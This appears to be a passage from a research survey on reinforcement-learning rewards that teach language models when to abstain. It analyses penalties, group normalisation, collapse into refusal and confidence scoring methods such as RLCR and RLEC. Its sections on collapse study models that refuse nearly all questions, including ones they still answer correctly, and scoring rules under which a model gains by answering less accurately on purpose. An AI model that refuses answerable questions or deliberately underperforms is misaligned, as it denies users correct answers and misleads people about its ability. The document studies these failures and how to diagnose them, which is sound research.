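| AWA-RL, γ = 0.125 | 54.5% | 33.0% | 12.5% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.25 | 50.9% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
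| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 48.4% | 21.0% | 30.6% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |

The researchers prefer γ = 0.2, which scores best on RA-F1, their combined measure of overall accuracy and accuracy when answering. Whether AWA-RL beats a fixed reward depends on how many points an error loses. If an error loses half a point, the best AWA-RL agent scores 39.0 per hundred questions and the best agent with a fixed reward scores 37.3. If it loses one point, they are nearly level at 29.9 and 29.7. If it loses three, the fixed reward of 0.8 scores 2.7, while AWA-RL at its most cautious setting scores −1.9.

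AWA-RL had a much larger advantage without warm-up. A fixed reward of only 0.05 for abstaining produced an agent that abstained on 99.9% of questions and got none right. Trained without that reward, the same agent got 49.3% right, far above the roughly 5% success rate at which answering becomes worthwhile. But the agent could not search well at the start, and when every attempt in a group fails, group normalisation makes the 0.05 difference between abstaining and answering wrongly count as much as a difference of 1. AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 avoided this collapse, answering 45.9% of questions correctly and 29.5% wrongly, and abstaining on 24.6%. With γ = 1, the agent got only 32.2% right, and it was less accurate on the questions it answered than the agent trained with no reward for abstaining.

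### Paying for abstention on unanswerable questions

A designer can add unanswerable questions and reward the agent for saying they have no answer, instead of penalising errors. Song, Shi and Zhao did this with altered mathematics problems in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. Zhou and colleagues tried it with TimeQA, whose questions depend on dates, and gave the model a document with each question. One question is who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, and the right response is "No Answer".

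The model earns 1 point for saying "No Answer" if the question is unanswerable and 0 otherwise. It earns up to 2 points for answering an answerable question, depending on how closely the answer matches the reference, and loses nothing for a wrong answer. The model rarely abstained when 12.4% of the questions were unanswerable, but it always abstained when the researchers raised the share to 50%.

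A simple calculation reproduces both outcomes. Let u be the share of unanswerable questions and v the average points the model earns by answering an answerable one. If the model can't tell the two kinds apart, always answering earns (1 − u)v and always abstaining earns u, so always abstaining is better when

v < u/(1 − u).

Abstaining every time scores better than answering only if v is below 0.14 when 12.4% of questions are unanswerable, or below 1 when 50% are. Even after full training on the original mix, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged only about 1 point per question for its answers, so a less trained version would do better on the 50% mix by abstaining every time.

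Zhang and colleagues saw a similar sensitivity when they mixed unanswerable questions into their search agent's training and tested it on answerable ones. Without warm-up, the agent abstained on 6% of the test questions when 10% of its training questions were unanswerable, and on 52% when 30% were. After warm-up, it abstained on less than 2% at every proportion of unanswerable training questions.

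Abstention learned from TimeQA also failed to transfer. Before training, Zhou and colleagues' model declined 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, but it also needlessly declined 1,047 answerable ones. After reinforcement learning on the easier TimeQA questions, it declined 11 of those 1,531 questions. Wei and colleagues' model abstained on unfamiliar question sets, but it was larger and had different training data, so the reward may not be the only reason for the difference.

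Wei and colleagues' CRAG results allow a more direct comparison. Rewarding abstention only on questions beyond the model's knowledge left 30.6% of answers wrong, while penalising errors on all questions left 19.4%. Combining the two did slightly worse than the penalty alone. The researchers attribute this to the labels, which describe what the model knew before training and become outdated as it learns.

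An unanswerable training question can teach the agent to recognise that no record of the Brannock workforce exists. It gives the agent no reason to abstain when the record exists but the search has missed it, because a wrong guess in that case carries no penalty. Penalising errors gives it a reason to abstain in both cases and doesn't require labelling which questions are unanswerable.

### Penalty and abstention across the experiments

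The table below converts each fixed reward to the equivalent λ. If agents followed the ideal rule, raising the penalty would make them give up only the answers whose chance of being right lies between the old threshold and the new one. The fourth column estimates how many of those answers were right, by comparing each model with the one trained at the next lower penalty. The last column gives the range the thresholds imply. The estimates are approximate because separately trained models can also differ in skill.

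| Model and questions | λ | Abstained | Right among answers given up | Ideal range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, mathematics (Mohamadi and colleagues) | 1 | 6% | 14% | 0–50% |
| | 2 | 8% | 90% | 50–67% |
| | 5 | 13% | 83% | 67–83% |
| | 10 | 34% | 88% | 83–91% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, medicine (Mohamadi and colleagues) | 1 | 46% | 39% | 0–50% |
| | 2 | 79% | 49% | 50–67% |
| | 5 | 93% | 69% | 67–83% |
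| | 10 | 99.6% | – | 83–91% |
| Qwen3-4B, medicine (Jha and colleagues) | 0.33 | 0% | – | 0–25% |
| | 0.6 | 7% | 9% | 25–38% |
| | 1 | 16% | 41% | 38–50% |
| | 1.86 | 41% | 32% | 50–65% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, medicine (Jha and colleagues) | 0.33 | 0% | – | 0–25% |
| | 0.6 | 7% | 38% | 25–38% |
| | 1 | 78% | 44% | 38–50% |
| | 1.86 | 100% | 71% | 50–65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG (Wei and colleagues) | 0.33 | 15% | 17% | 0–25% |
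| | 1 | 24% | 13% | 25–50% |
| | 3 | 34% | 63% | 50–75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, search after warm-up (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.25 | 24% | 28% | 0–20% |
| | 0.67 | 34% | 19% | 20–40% |
| | 1.5 | 42% | 37% | 40–60% |
| | 4 | 44% | 60% | 60–80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, search without warm-up (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.05 | 99.9% | 50% | 0–5% |

At λ = 1, abstention ranges from 6% to 78% across models. Most of this spread is consistent with the ideal rule, because the models differ in how often they are right. Granite was right on about half the medical questions and had little ability to tell which, so a 50% threshold put most of its answers near the break-even point. Decision theory predicts a jump in abstention like Granite's, from 7% to 78%, when a model treats the questions as a single group.

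Some models abstained too much. The search agent without warm-up was the extreme case: half the answers it gave up were right, although the threshold was 5%. Granite at λ = 1.86 gave up its last answers although 71% of them were right. Of the answers the mathematics model gave up at λ = 2, 90% were right, but these were only 2% of all answers.

Others answered too readily. The answers that Llama gave at λ = 0.33 but not at λ = 1 were right only 13% of the time, well below the 25% threshold at the lower penalty. At λ = 4, the search agent was right on 75% of the questions it answered, below the 80% it needed, so it would have scored more by never answering. Jha and colleagues' Qwen model also seems to have answered too much at λ = 1, but their test set had only about 100 questions, and the 32% in the table is based on about 24 of them.

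Because of these departures, the model trained with the intended penalty is not always the best one to deploy. On the mathematics problems, when each error lost 2 points, the model trained at λ = 1 scored slightly better than the one trained at λ = 2. When each error lost 5 points, the λ = 2 model scored slightly better than the λ = 5 model. On the medical questions, when each error lost 1 point, the λ = 2 model earned 10.7 points per hundred questions and the λ = 1 model earned 10.0. A designer with enough resources should train models at two or three penalties around the intended one, score each at the intended λ on held-out questions, and keep the best.

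## Why training can end in refusing everything or ignoring the penalty

Training with a wrong-answer penalty sometimes produces a model that abstains on every question, including those it would have got right. Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model did this with λ = 20. In other runs, the model behaves much the same whatever the penalty is. The answering threshold λ/(1 + λ) predicts neither result, because it describes the best policy, while training only adjusts the current policy in small steps. Those steps can lead away from the best policy, and some training algorithms remove the size of the penalty before taking each step.

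### How a model stops answering

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a model can learn to refuse everything. Suppose it starts out answering nearly every question, but most of its training questions are too hard for it. Its wrong answers lose points, so each update makes answering less likely. This affects easy questions too, because whether the model answers depends on an internal confidence signal that differs only to a limited degree between easy and hard questions. Soon nearly all its attempts are abstentions, which score 0, so it has little chance to learn that it should answer the easy questions.

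The KL anchor can fail to stop the model from refusing everything. It pulls the model toward a starting model that answered nearly everything, but its gradient on the decision to answer shrinks as answers become rare, by the same factor as the reward's gradient. Once the model has almost stopped answering, neither the anchor nor the reward has much effect.

The collapse needs three conditions, and in the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse, removing any one of them prevents it:

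- Answering every question loses points on average.
- All questions share a confidence signal with a limited range.
- Abstention is an action that the model can choose during training.

Suppose 80% of the training questions are hard, with a 25% chance of a right answer, and 20% are easy, with a 95% chance. At λ = 4.5, the threshold for answering is 82%, so the model should answer only the easy questions. Answering a hard question loses 3.125 points on average, while answering an easy one earns 0.725.

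| Policy | Questions answered | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | −2.36 |
| Answer a random 1% | 1% | −0.02 |
| Abstain on everything | 0% | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 20% | +0.15 |

A model that collapses from the first row to the second improves its average reward by 2.33 points, so the reward curve looks like successful training. Che and colleagues show that the remaining loss then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time, and the curve flattens just below 0. The best policy would earn only 0.15 points more, which is easy to miss on a graph that starts at −2.36. The collapse is obvious from coverage, which falls from 100% to 1%.

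### The mathematics of the collapse

Let v be the model's internal score for answering a question. The probability of answering is P = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), which is 50% at v = 0 and about 0.1% at v = −7. An answer earns m = (1 + λ)q − λ on average and an abstention earns 0, so the expected reward is Pm. A small increase in v raises P by P(1 − P) times that increase, so the reward's pull on v is

P(1 − P)m.

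The anchor subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current model and the starting one, whose score was v₀. The anchor's pull on v is

−βP(1 − P)(v − v₀).

Adding the two gives

P(1 − P)[m − β(v − v₀)].

The factor P(1 − P) multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. Both terms therefore approach 0 as P approaches 0.

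If each question had its own v, this would only slow training down. The pulls balance at v = v₀ + m/β. With β = 0.01, that is 312 below the starting score for a hard question in the example and 72 above it for an easy one, so the model would learn to refuse the hard question and answer the easy one. But in Che and colleagues' model, v is the sum of a part common to all questions and a part that depends on confidence. Hard questions lower the common part, which lowers the scores of easy questions too. The model can answer easy questions again only if the part that depends on confidence spreads out far enough to compensate. If the common part is −10 and the other part ranges from 0 to 6, even the easiest question has a score of −4 and a 1.8% chance of an answer. The spread grows only with the logarithm of training time, so each further increase takes much longer than the last.

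Strengthening the anchor has a limited effect because the divergence from the starting model has an upper limit. If a model starts by answering 88% of questions, abstaining on everything produces a divergence of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. At β = 0.01, the anchor deducts 0.02 points for this, while answering 88% of the questions in the example loses about 2.1 points. Che and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.001 and 0.05, and the largest of these would deduct about 0.1 points.

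If the divergence is instead measured in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the current one, it grows without limit as P approaches 0 and its pull does not vanish. In theory, the model then keeps answering at a rate roughly proportional to β. A bonus for varied outputs, another common addition to training, loses its pull in the same way as the usual anchor.

### The test on a language model

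Che and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions at λ = 4.5. As in the example, 80% of the questions were hard (15% to 35% right) and 20% were easy (at least 90% right). The model began each response by choosing between two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could directly read the probability that it would answer. They used an algorithm that does not divide rewards by their spread, so group normalisation could not have caused the result.

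They tracked 500 easy questions held out of training. To check whether the model could still answer them, they removed the option to refuse and sampled 256 answers to each. They also trained a control model with the same questions, anchor and random choices, but kept the hard questions' rewards from affecting the updates.

| Measure on the easy questions | With the penalty on all questions | Control |
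|---|---|---|
| Median probability of answering, start | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Median probability of answering, step 10 | 0.004 to 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Median probability of answering, step 8,000 | At most 0.00002 | 1.000 |
| Right when forced to answer | 94% to 97% | – |

All three pairs of runs gave this result. The rewards on harder questions had therefore caused the model to stop answering other questions that it could still get right. At the end of training, the reward had no measurable pull on the model, and the anchor's pull was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control, the reward's pull was 108. The average reward rose early in two of the three collapsing runs. In the third, the collapse ended before the researchers had finished measuring the trend.

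Che and colleagues also checked whether their grading had made the hard questions look harder than they were. They re-marked 3,600 answers by hand and found that the grading program had marked some correct answers wrong. After correcting for this, average accuracy on the training questions is about 46%, still far below the 82% at which answering everything would break even.

A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version collapsed and then recovered. This model was more cautious from the start. Given the option to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer, compared with 91% without the option. Its median probability of answering fell to around 0.0001 by step 10 and stayed there for about 6,000 steps, then returned to 1.0 between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The mean reached only 0.65, which suggests that the model still refused about a third of the easy questions. The control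 rose from 0.56 to 0.93 in the first ten steps and then to 1.0.

In theory, such recoveries are possible, but their timing depends heavily on the penalty. In Che and colleagues' simulations, which assumed an average accuracy of 55%, the model was answering questions by step 10 at every penalty (λ) up to 3.5. At λ = 4, it took about 7,400 steps to start answering with a strong confidence signal, 21,000 with a medium one and more than 10 million with a weak one. Answering every question loses points on average at any λ above 1.2 in these simulations, so a negative average score makes a long collapse possible but not certain.

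### How group normalisation erases the penalty

Group normalisation causes a different problem because it can cancel out the size of the penalty, λ. Che and colleagues, Yang and colleagues (EchoSpec) and He and colleagues (RLEC) all reported this in 2026. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times and produces six wrong answers, each with a reward of −λ, and two abstentions, each with a reward of 0. The mean reward is −0.75λ, and subtracting it gives −0.25λ for each wrong answer and +0.75λ for each abstention. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.433λ, then gives about −0.58 and +1.73, whatever the value of λ.

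| Penalty λ | Wrong answer, mean subtracted | Abstention, mean subtracted | Wrong answer, normalised | Abstention, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.025 | +0.075 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 1 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 10 | −2.5 | +7.5 | −0.58 | +1.73 |

The same cancellation occurs in any group with only two different rewards. For a group of G attempts with k abstentions and the rest wrong answers, Yang and colleagues give normalised values of √((G − k)/k) for an abstention and −√(k/(G − k)) for a wrong answer, neither of which contains λ.

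After normalisation, λ affects only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. With two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, an abstention has a normalised value of +0.30 at λ = 1 and +0.89 at λ = 9. He et al. found that such groups were rare in their training runs and became rarer, while groups with a single outcome, which have no effect on the model, came to dominate. When they repeated an earlier attempt to train one model with many penalties using GRPO, the model's abstention rates at target accuracies of 10%, 50% and 90% were almost identical throughout training.

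Normalisation does not always fully remove the penalty's effect. Wei and colleagues trained their TruthRL models with GRPO, and abstention still rose with the penalty. Their starting model got about half the questions right, which would make groups containing correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions more common than on very hard questions.

#### Too much abstention at a small penalty

Within 50 steps of training with group normalisation and λ = 0.1, Yang and colleagues' search agent was abstaining on 61% to 79% of the questions that had an answer in the corpus, even though the basic answering threshold at that penalty is only 9%.

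Comparing two groups of eight responses shows how this can happen. One has six wrong answers and two abstentions, and the other has one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. After subtracting the mean, the two abstentions have a combined value of +0.15 in the first group and −0.125 in the second, so the groups nearly balance. Dividing by each group's standard deviation changes these values to +3.46 and −0.35, so the group without a right answer encourages abstention about ten times as strongly as the other discourages it. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter agent got fewer than one in five of the test questions right, so groups without a right answer were probably common. The same rescaling contributed to the collapse of Zhang and colleagues' search agent, which received only 0.05 points for abstaining.

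Yang and colleagues' remedy was to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. With this change, in runs without their imitation stage, raising λ increased abstention on questions with hidden evidence from 31% at λ = 0 to 41% at 0.05, 42% at 0.1 and 45% at 0.2. Accuracy on the unaltered corpus fell from 24.7% to 20.9% over the same range.

#### Too little abstention at a large penalty

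Normalisation can also favour answers that the penalty should discourage. Once a model has nearly stopped answering a question, a group of eight contains at most one answer. The normalised value of that answer is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the size of λ. Training therefore favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. At λ = 4.5, answering a question with a 60% chance of success loses 1.2 points on average, but the normalised value of an answer averages 0.6 × 2.65 − 0.4 × 2.65, or +0.53.

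When the model answers more often, the penalty regains some of its effect and lowers the answering rate again. For questions with success rates between 50% and 82%, Che and colleagues' theory predicts that the rate settles at roughly one answer per group. The number of attempts per group then determines how often the model answers these questions, though designers usually choose that number based on how much computing it requires.

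A test of this used a small decision component that read Qwen2.5-1.5B's internal signal for answering, with groups of 64 and 256 attempts and penalties of 1, 4 and 9. When answers were rarer than about one per group, the size of the penalty made no difference to the update. The answering rate at which the penalty stopped affecting the update was 3.8 times lower with 256 attempts than with 64, close to the predicted factor of 4.

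Removing the division by the standard deviation restores the penalty's influence, but the model can still collapse into refusal, as Che and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model did. The division does speed up the collapse while answers are still common. In theory, ten times as much training at that stage cuts the remaining loss to about a hundredth with the division, compared with about a tenth without it.

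### Runs that did not collapse

TruthRL, trained with λ = 1, still answered 76% of its test questions. Che and colleagues give two reasons why this fits their theory. First, when normalisation replaces the designer's penalty with an effective penalty of 1, it changes nothing for a model trained with λ = 1. Second, answering everything may not have lost points on average, because TruthRL's prompts included retrieved documents that made the questions easier. The published results support the second reason, since the untrained model got slightly more of the test questions right than wrong.

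Neither reason explains why Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model with λ = 10 recovered by step 300 after its abstention rate on easy puzzles spiked to 97%. Answering everything would have lost points at that penalty, since even the model fully trained without a penalty, which was right on about 84% of puzzles, would have averaged about −0.76 points per puzzle. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the recovery as evidence that the model was learning which puzzles to answer and had not lost its ability to solve them.

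The model may have recovered quickly because it never stopped answering completely. If it abstained on 97% of attempts at each easy puzzle, 22% of groups of eight attempts would still contain at least one answer, and training could reinforce the right ones. Che and colleagues' larger model had a 0.01% chance of answering, at which only about one group in 1,250 would contain an answer. The puzzle model also reasoned before deciding whether to abstain, which may have given it a clearer signal of difficulty than a model has when it must decide with its first token. However, reasoning first did not prevent the complete refusal at λ = 20.

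The evidence for the collapse theory is limited. The proof covers a simple decision rule with four adjustable numbers. Its extension to full text generation assumes that answers and refusals use separate parameters, but in an ordinary language model they share them. The live test partly addresses this problem, but it used one model family, short questions and a training set built to meet the first condition. Ordinary refusals, which a model writes in its own words at any point in a response, remain untested. The speed of the collapse also depends on the size of each training step, so other models may take much longer than ten steps to collapse.

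### A checklist for diagnosing a run

1. **Before training, calculate the expected score for answering everything.** Remove the option to abstain, measure the model's accuracy A on the training questions and calculate (1 + λ)A − λ. The result is 0 when λ = A/(1 − A), so a model with 39% accuracy loses points on average at any λ above 0.64. Negative scores are common on hard factual questions. When AA-Omniscience, a leaderboard that deducts one point per error, launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 frontier models scored above 0.

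2. **During training, measure accuracy under forced answering.** Keep a set of easy questions out of training and regularly make the model answer all of them. If it abstains on most of them but is still right 95% of the time when forced, it has lost the habit of answering and kept the ability. If forced accuracy falls too, the problem is a loss of skill, and a different penalty is unlikely to be enough to fix it.

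3. **Track coverage separately for each level of difficulty.** Sort the questions by the starting model's success rate. Selective abstention lowers coverage on hard questions and preserves it on easy ones, whereas a collapse lowers both. A designer can test whether the penalty has any effect by running two short trials with very different values of λ and comparing coverage at each level.

4. **Count the outcomes in each group of attempts.** The share of groups with all three outcomes shows how much of the penalty's size can survive normalisation. The share of groups with nothing but abstentions shows how little the model can still learn. If the chance of answering is 0.1%, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions.

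The results suggest different repairs for different symptoms:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of easy questions is near 0, forced accuracy is high and the reward is just below 0 | Collapse into refusal | Restart with a lower λ or a larger share of easy questions, or train the model to report its confidence instead of abstaining |
| Coverage is the same at very different penalties | Group normalisation has erased λ | Subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation |
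| Abstention is high although λ is small, and most groups contain no right answer | Group normalisation has enlarged a small penalty | Remove the division, and warm the model up on worked examples |
| Training becomes unstable after removing the division | A large λ now produces large updates | Multiply all the rewards by the same small number |
| Coverage of easy questions drops, but some groups still contain answers | Possibly a temporary spike in abstention | Continue for a limited number of steps and watch whether coverage recovers |

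In the 80/20 example with λ = 4.5, answering everything would earn points on average only if hard questions made up less than 19% of the training set. Such a set would contain few examples of when to abstain. Lowering λ instead would lower the threshold the model learns, and raising λ again later could restart the collapse.

Some versions of GRPO discard groups that contain only abstentions and sample new ones, but this does not fix the collapse. Che and colleagues prove that it leaves the reward's average effect on training per attempt unchanged. If the system had a 0.1% chance of answering, it would have to generate about 125 groups of eight attempts to get one it could use.

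## Training one model for many levels of risk

A fixed penalty λ sets a single answering threshold, λ/(1 + λ). A developer whose users need different thresholds must therefore train a separate model for each threshold, as Mohamadi and colleagues did, or train one model that can adjust its threshold.

One model can adapt to different levels of risk in two ways. It can always answer and report its chance of being right, and a separate program can compare that figure with each user's threshold. Alternatively, the prompt can state the threshold, and the model can answer or abstain based on it.

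### Scoring a reported confidence

To train a model to report its confidence, the developer needs a score that is best when the report is honest. The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of being right:

| Reported confidence | Brier score if right | Brier score if wrong | Average |
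|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

The honest report has the lowest average. If c is the reported confidence and q the true chance, the average score is

(c − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is 0 when c = q, and the second doesn't depend on the report, so reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. Statisticians call any score with this property a proper scoring rule.

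In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) start with the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtract the Brier score. They call this method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). An answer given with 80% confidence earns 0.96 if right and loses 0.64 if wrong. If the model honestly reports its chance q of being right, its average reward is q − q(1 − q), or q², so it also gains by being right more often.

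The logarithmic score is also proper, but it has no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier score, a model with a 50% chance of being right would average about −0.19 points, but it could score 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence.

He and colleagues show that the RLCR reward in effect trains the model for every confidence threshold at once. Suppose a program releases the model's answer only if the reported confidence is at least t, and scores 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The RLCR reward is exactly twice the average of this score over all thresholds from 0 to 100%.

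### Results with RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both paragraphs. The model output its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and then a confidence score. To measure calibration error, the researchers grouped answers by confidence score and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

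| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other sets | Calibration error, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| The same, with a second model that predicts errors | 63.0% | 7 points | 53.9% | 24 points |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

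RLCR nearly removed the calibration error on HotpotQA without much loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the error was still 21 points, which is large enough to make a threshold unreliable. On mathematics, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 26 points to 10, the same as the second model.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the model rewarded only for right answers to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 37 points to 34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its error from 3 points to 9, but more than halved the length of its responses.

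Low calibration error is not enough for a threshold to work. A model that reported 62% confidence for every HotpotQA answer would be almost perfectly calibrated, but a program using those reports could only release every answer or none. That model's Brier score would be about 0.24, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. RLCR gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for random reports. RLCR's reports therefore separate right answers from wrong ones only moderately well.

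In RLCR, the model's stated confidence is its estimate of the chance that an answer is correct, whether or not the evidence supports that answer. A developer who wants a threshold for grounding could instead score the stated confidence against a grounding check, though errors in the check would affect the scores.

### Why correctness needs more weight

Che and colleagues propose reported confidence as a way to avoid collapse into refusal, since a model that answers every training question can't stop answering. They argue that the reward for correctness should be larger than in RLCR. If a right answer earns α points before the Brier score is subtracted, an honest model averages

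αq − q(1 − q).

| Chance of being right | α = 0 (Brier score only) | α = 1 (RLCR) | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | −0.048 | 0.003 | 0.053 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 1.71 |

Under the Brier score alone, a model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports 30% confidence loses 0.21 points on average. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports 0% confidence, it loses nothing. Whenever its chance of being right is below 50%, the model gains by becoming slightly less accurate and honestly reporting the lower confidence. Damani and colleagues warn of the same problem in earlier methods that rewarded only calibration.

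At α = 1, greater accuracy always earns more, but the incentive almost disappears on the hardest questions. Raising the chance of being right from 0 to 5% adds 0.0025 points, compared with 0.0525 at α = 2. In general, the reward rises with accuracy, q, at a rate of α − 1 + 2q, which is positive for every question only if α is greater than 1. The most accurate honest answer still earns the most under RLCR, as Damani and colleagues proved, but the reward gives little signal for training when the model is almost always wrong.

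Che and colleagues tested α = 2 on the mix of easy and hard factual questions that had made their penalty-trained models stop answering. In three runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage at the 82% threshold rose from 47% to 78–81%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

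These results show that the model kept answering, but they are weaker evidence that the smaller model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. If its accuracy and Brier score cover the same questions, reporting 69% confidence on every question would have given a Brier score of about 0.21. The confidence also came from a small component that read the model's internal state, so the experiment did not test confidence stated in words. RLCR tested stated confidence, but with α = 1.

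### What a stated confidence measures

A model's stated confidence may reflect how likely it is to stand by an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. Later, each model was shown its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". The models stated their confidence before being told about this choice.

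The models' stated confidence predicted whether they would later release or withhold an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Kumaran measured how often confidence was higher for a released answer than for a withheld one, and how often it was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. Across 46 combinations of models, questions, prompts and confidence formats, the first rate averaged 16 percentage points higher than the second.

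The probability that a model assigned to its chosen answer showed no such difference on average. In the four models that answered without extended reasoning, this probability also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the stated confidence did. Kumaran then removed the part of the stated confidence that this probability could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would release the answer, but it ranked right answers above wrong ones a median of 49% of the time, no better than chance.

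The advantage of these internal probabilities only partly carried over to reasoning models. Stated confidence was better than the probabilities at ranking right answers above wrong ones in four of the seven available comparisons. A reasoning model may reach its answer long before writing it, so the probability of the final words may be a poor measure of its earlier uncertainty.

Kumaran studied general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Gemma. RLCR, by contrast, rewards a model for matching its reported confidence to its actual results, which should tie that confidence more closely to correctness. A developer can check this by comparing how well reported confidence separates right answers from wrong ones before and after training.

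### Putting the target in the prompt

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model to follow a confidence target in its prompt. Their method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, applies the open rubric of Kalai and colleagues, with a random target between 0 and 100% for each training question. The model made fewer errors as training progressed, but its rates of error and refusal barely depended on the target.

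He and colleagues trace this failure to group normalisation, which erased most of the difference between large and small penalties. Doubling the number of attempts per question from 8 to 16 did not solve the problem. Removing the division by the standard deviation restores the difference but exposes the model to very large penalties. With targets drawn evenly from 0 to 100%, one question in a hundred has a target above 99% and a penalty above 99 points, and a few such questions can dominate an update.

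Their method, RLEC (Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets), removes the division and gradually shrinks the rewards for high targets. It multiplies every reward by (1 − t)^b, where b rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training. At a target of 90%, the rewards are:

| Stage of training | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (b = 0) | 1 | −9 | 0 |
| Halfway (b = 0.5) | 0.32 | −2.85 | 0 |
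| End (b = 1) | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |

The answering threshold stays at 90%, but high targets gradually lose influence over the shared model. At a 50% target, the penalty for an error falls from 1 point at the start to 0.5 at the end. An error at the 90% target therefore counts nine times as much as one at the 50% target at first, but less than twice as much by the end.

He and colleagues also tried keeping b fixed. At b = 0, the model learned to distinguish targets early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. At b = 1, it barely distinguished them. At b = 0.5, it learned to distinguish them only after about 400 steps, although its final scores were slightly better than those of the gradual schedule. The researchers preferred the schedule because it preserved more accuracy when the model had to answer. They trained each version once, so small differences may be due to chance.

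### How closely RLEC follows the target

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 HotpotQA questions, with targets from 0 to 90%. On eight test sets, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%.

The model clearly responded to the target, but only 81% of its answers were correct, well short of 90%. Its error rate was nearly twice the 10% allowed. At the matching penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, its answers would lose about 0.9 points each on average, so an agent that always abstained would score better.

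The largest shortfalls were on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, the model was right about 5% of the time when it had to answer. When it could abstain, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell below the target by an average of 38 percentage points. On school mathematics, it met every target.

The researchers also compared RLEC with RLCR, using a program to apply each target to RLCR's reported confidence. "Forced accuracy" below is the share of right answers when the model cannot abstain, and "average shortfall" is the average amount by which accuracy on answered questions falls below the target. For a target t, the score is 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and the reported score is the average over ten targets.

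| Model and method | Forced accuracy | Average shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, RLCR | 57.4% | 9.0 points | 0.235 |
| 4 billion parameters, RLEC | 57.4% | 1.3 points | 0.214 |
| 30 billion parameters, RLCR | 64.2% | 2.5 points | 0.236 |
| 30 billion parameters, RLEC | 64.1% | 0.1 points | 0.261 |

The shortfall of 9.0 points for the smaller RLCR model is misleading. He and colleagues count accuracy as 0 when a model gives no answers at a target, so a model that meets every target up to 80% but answers nothing at 90% has an average shortfall of exactly 9 points. RLCR has exactly this shortfall on four of the eight test sets, so it was apparently too cautious at the highest target rather than overconfident. RLCR's score was higher than RLEC's.

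The larger RLEC model did better overall than RLCR, mainly because it lost fewer points on obscure facts and scored higher on HotpotQA. RLCR scored slightly higher on competition mathematics and the two sets of science questions. Both methods scored below 0 on SimpleQA-Verified, where abstaining every time would have been better.

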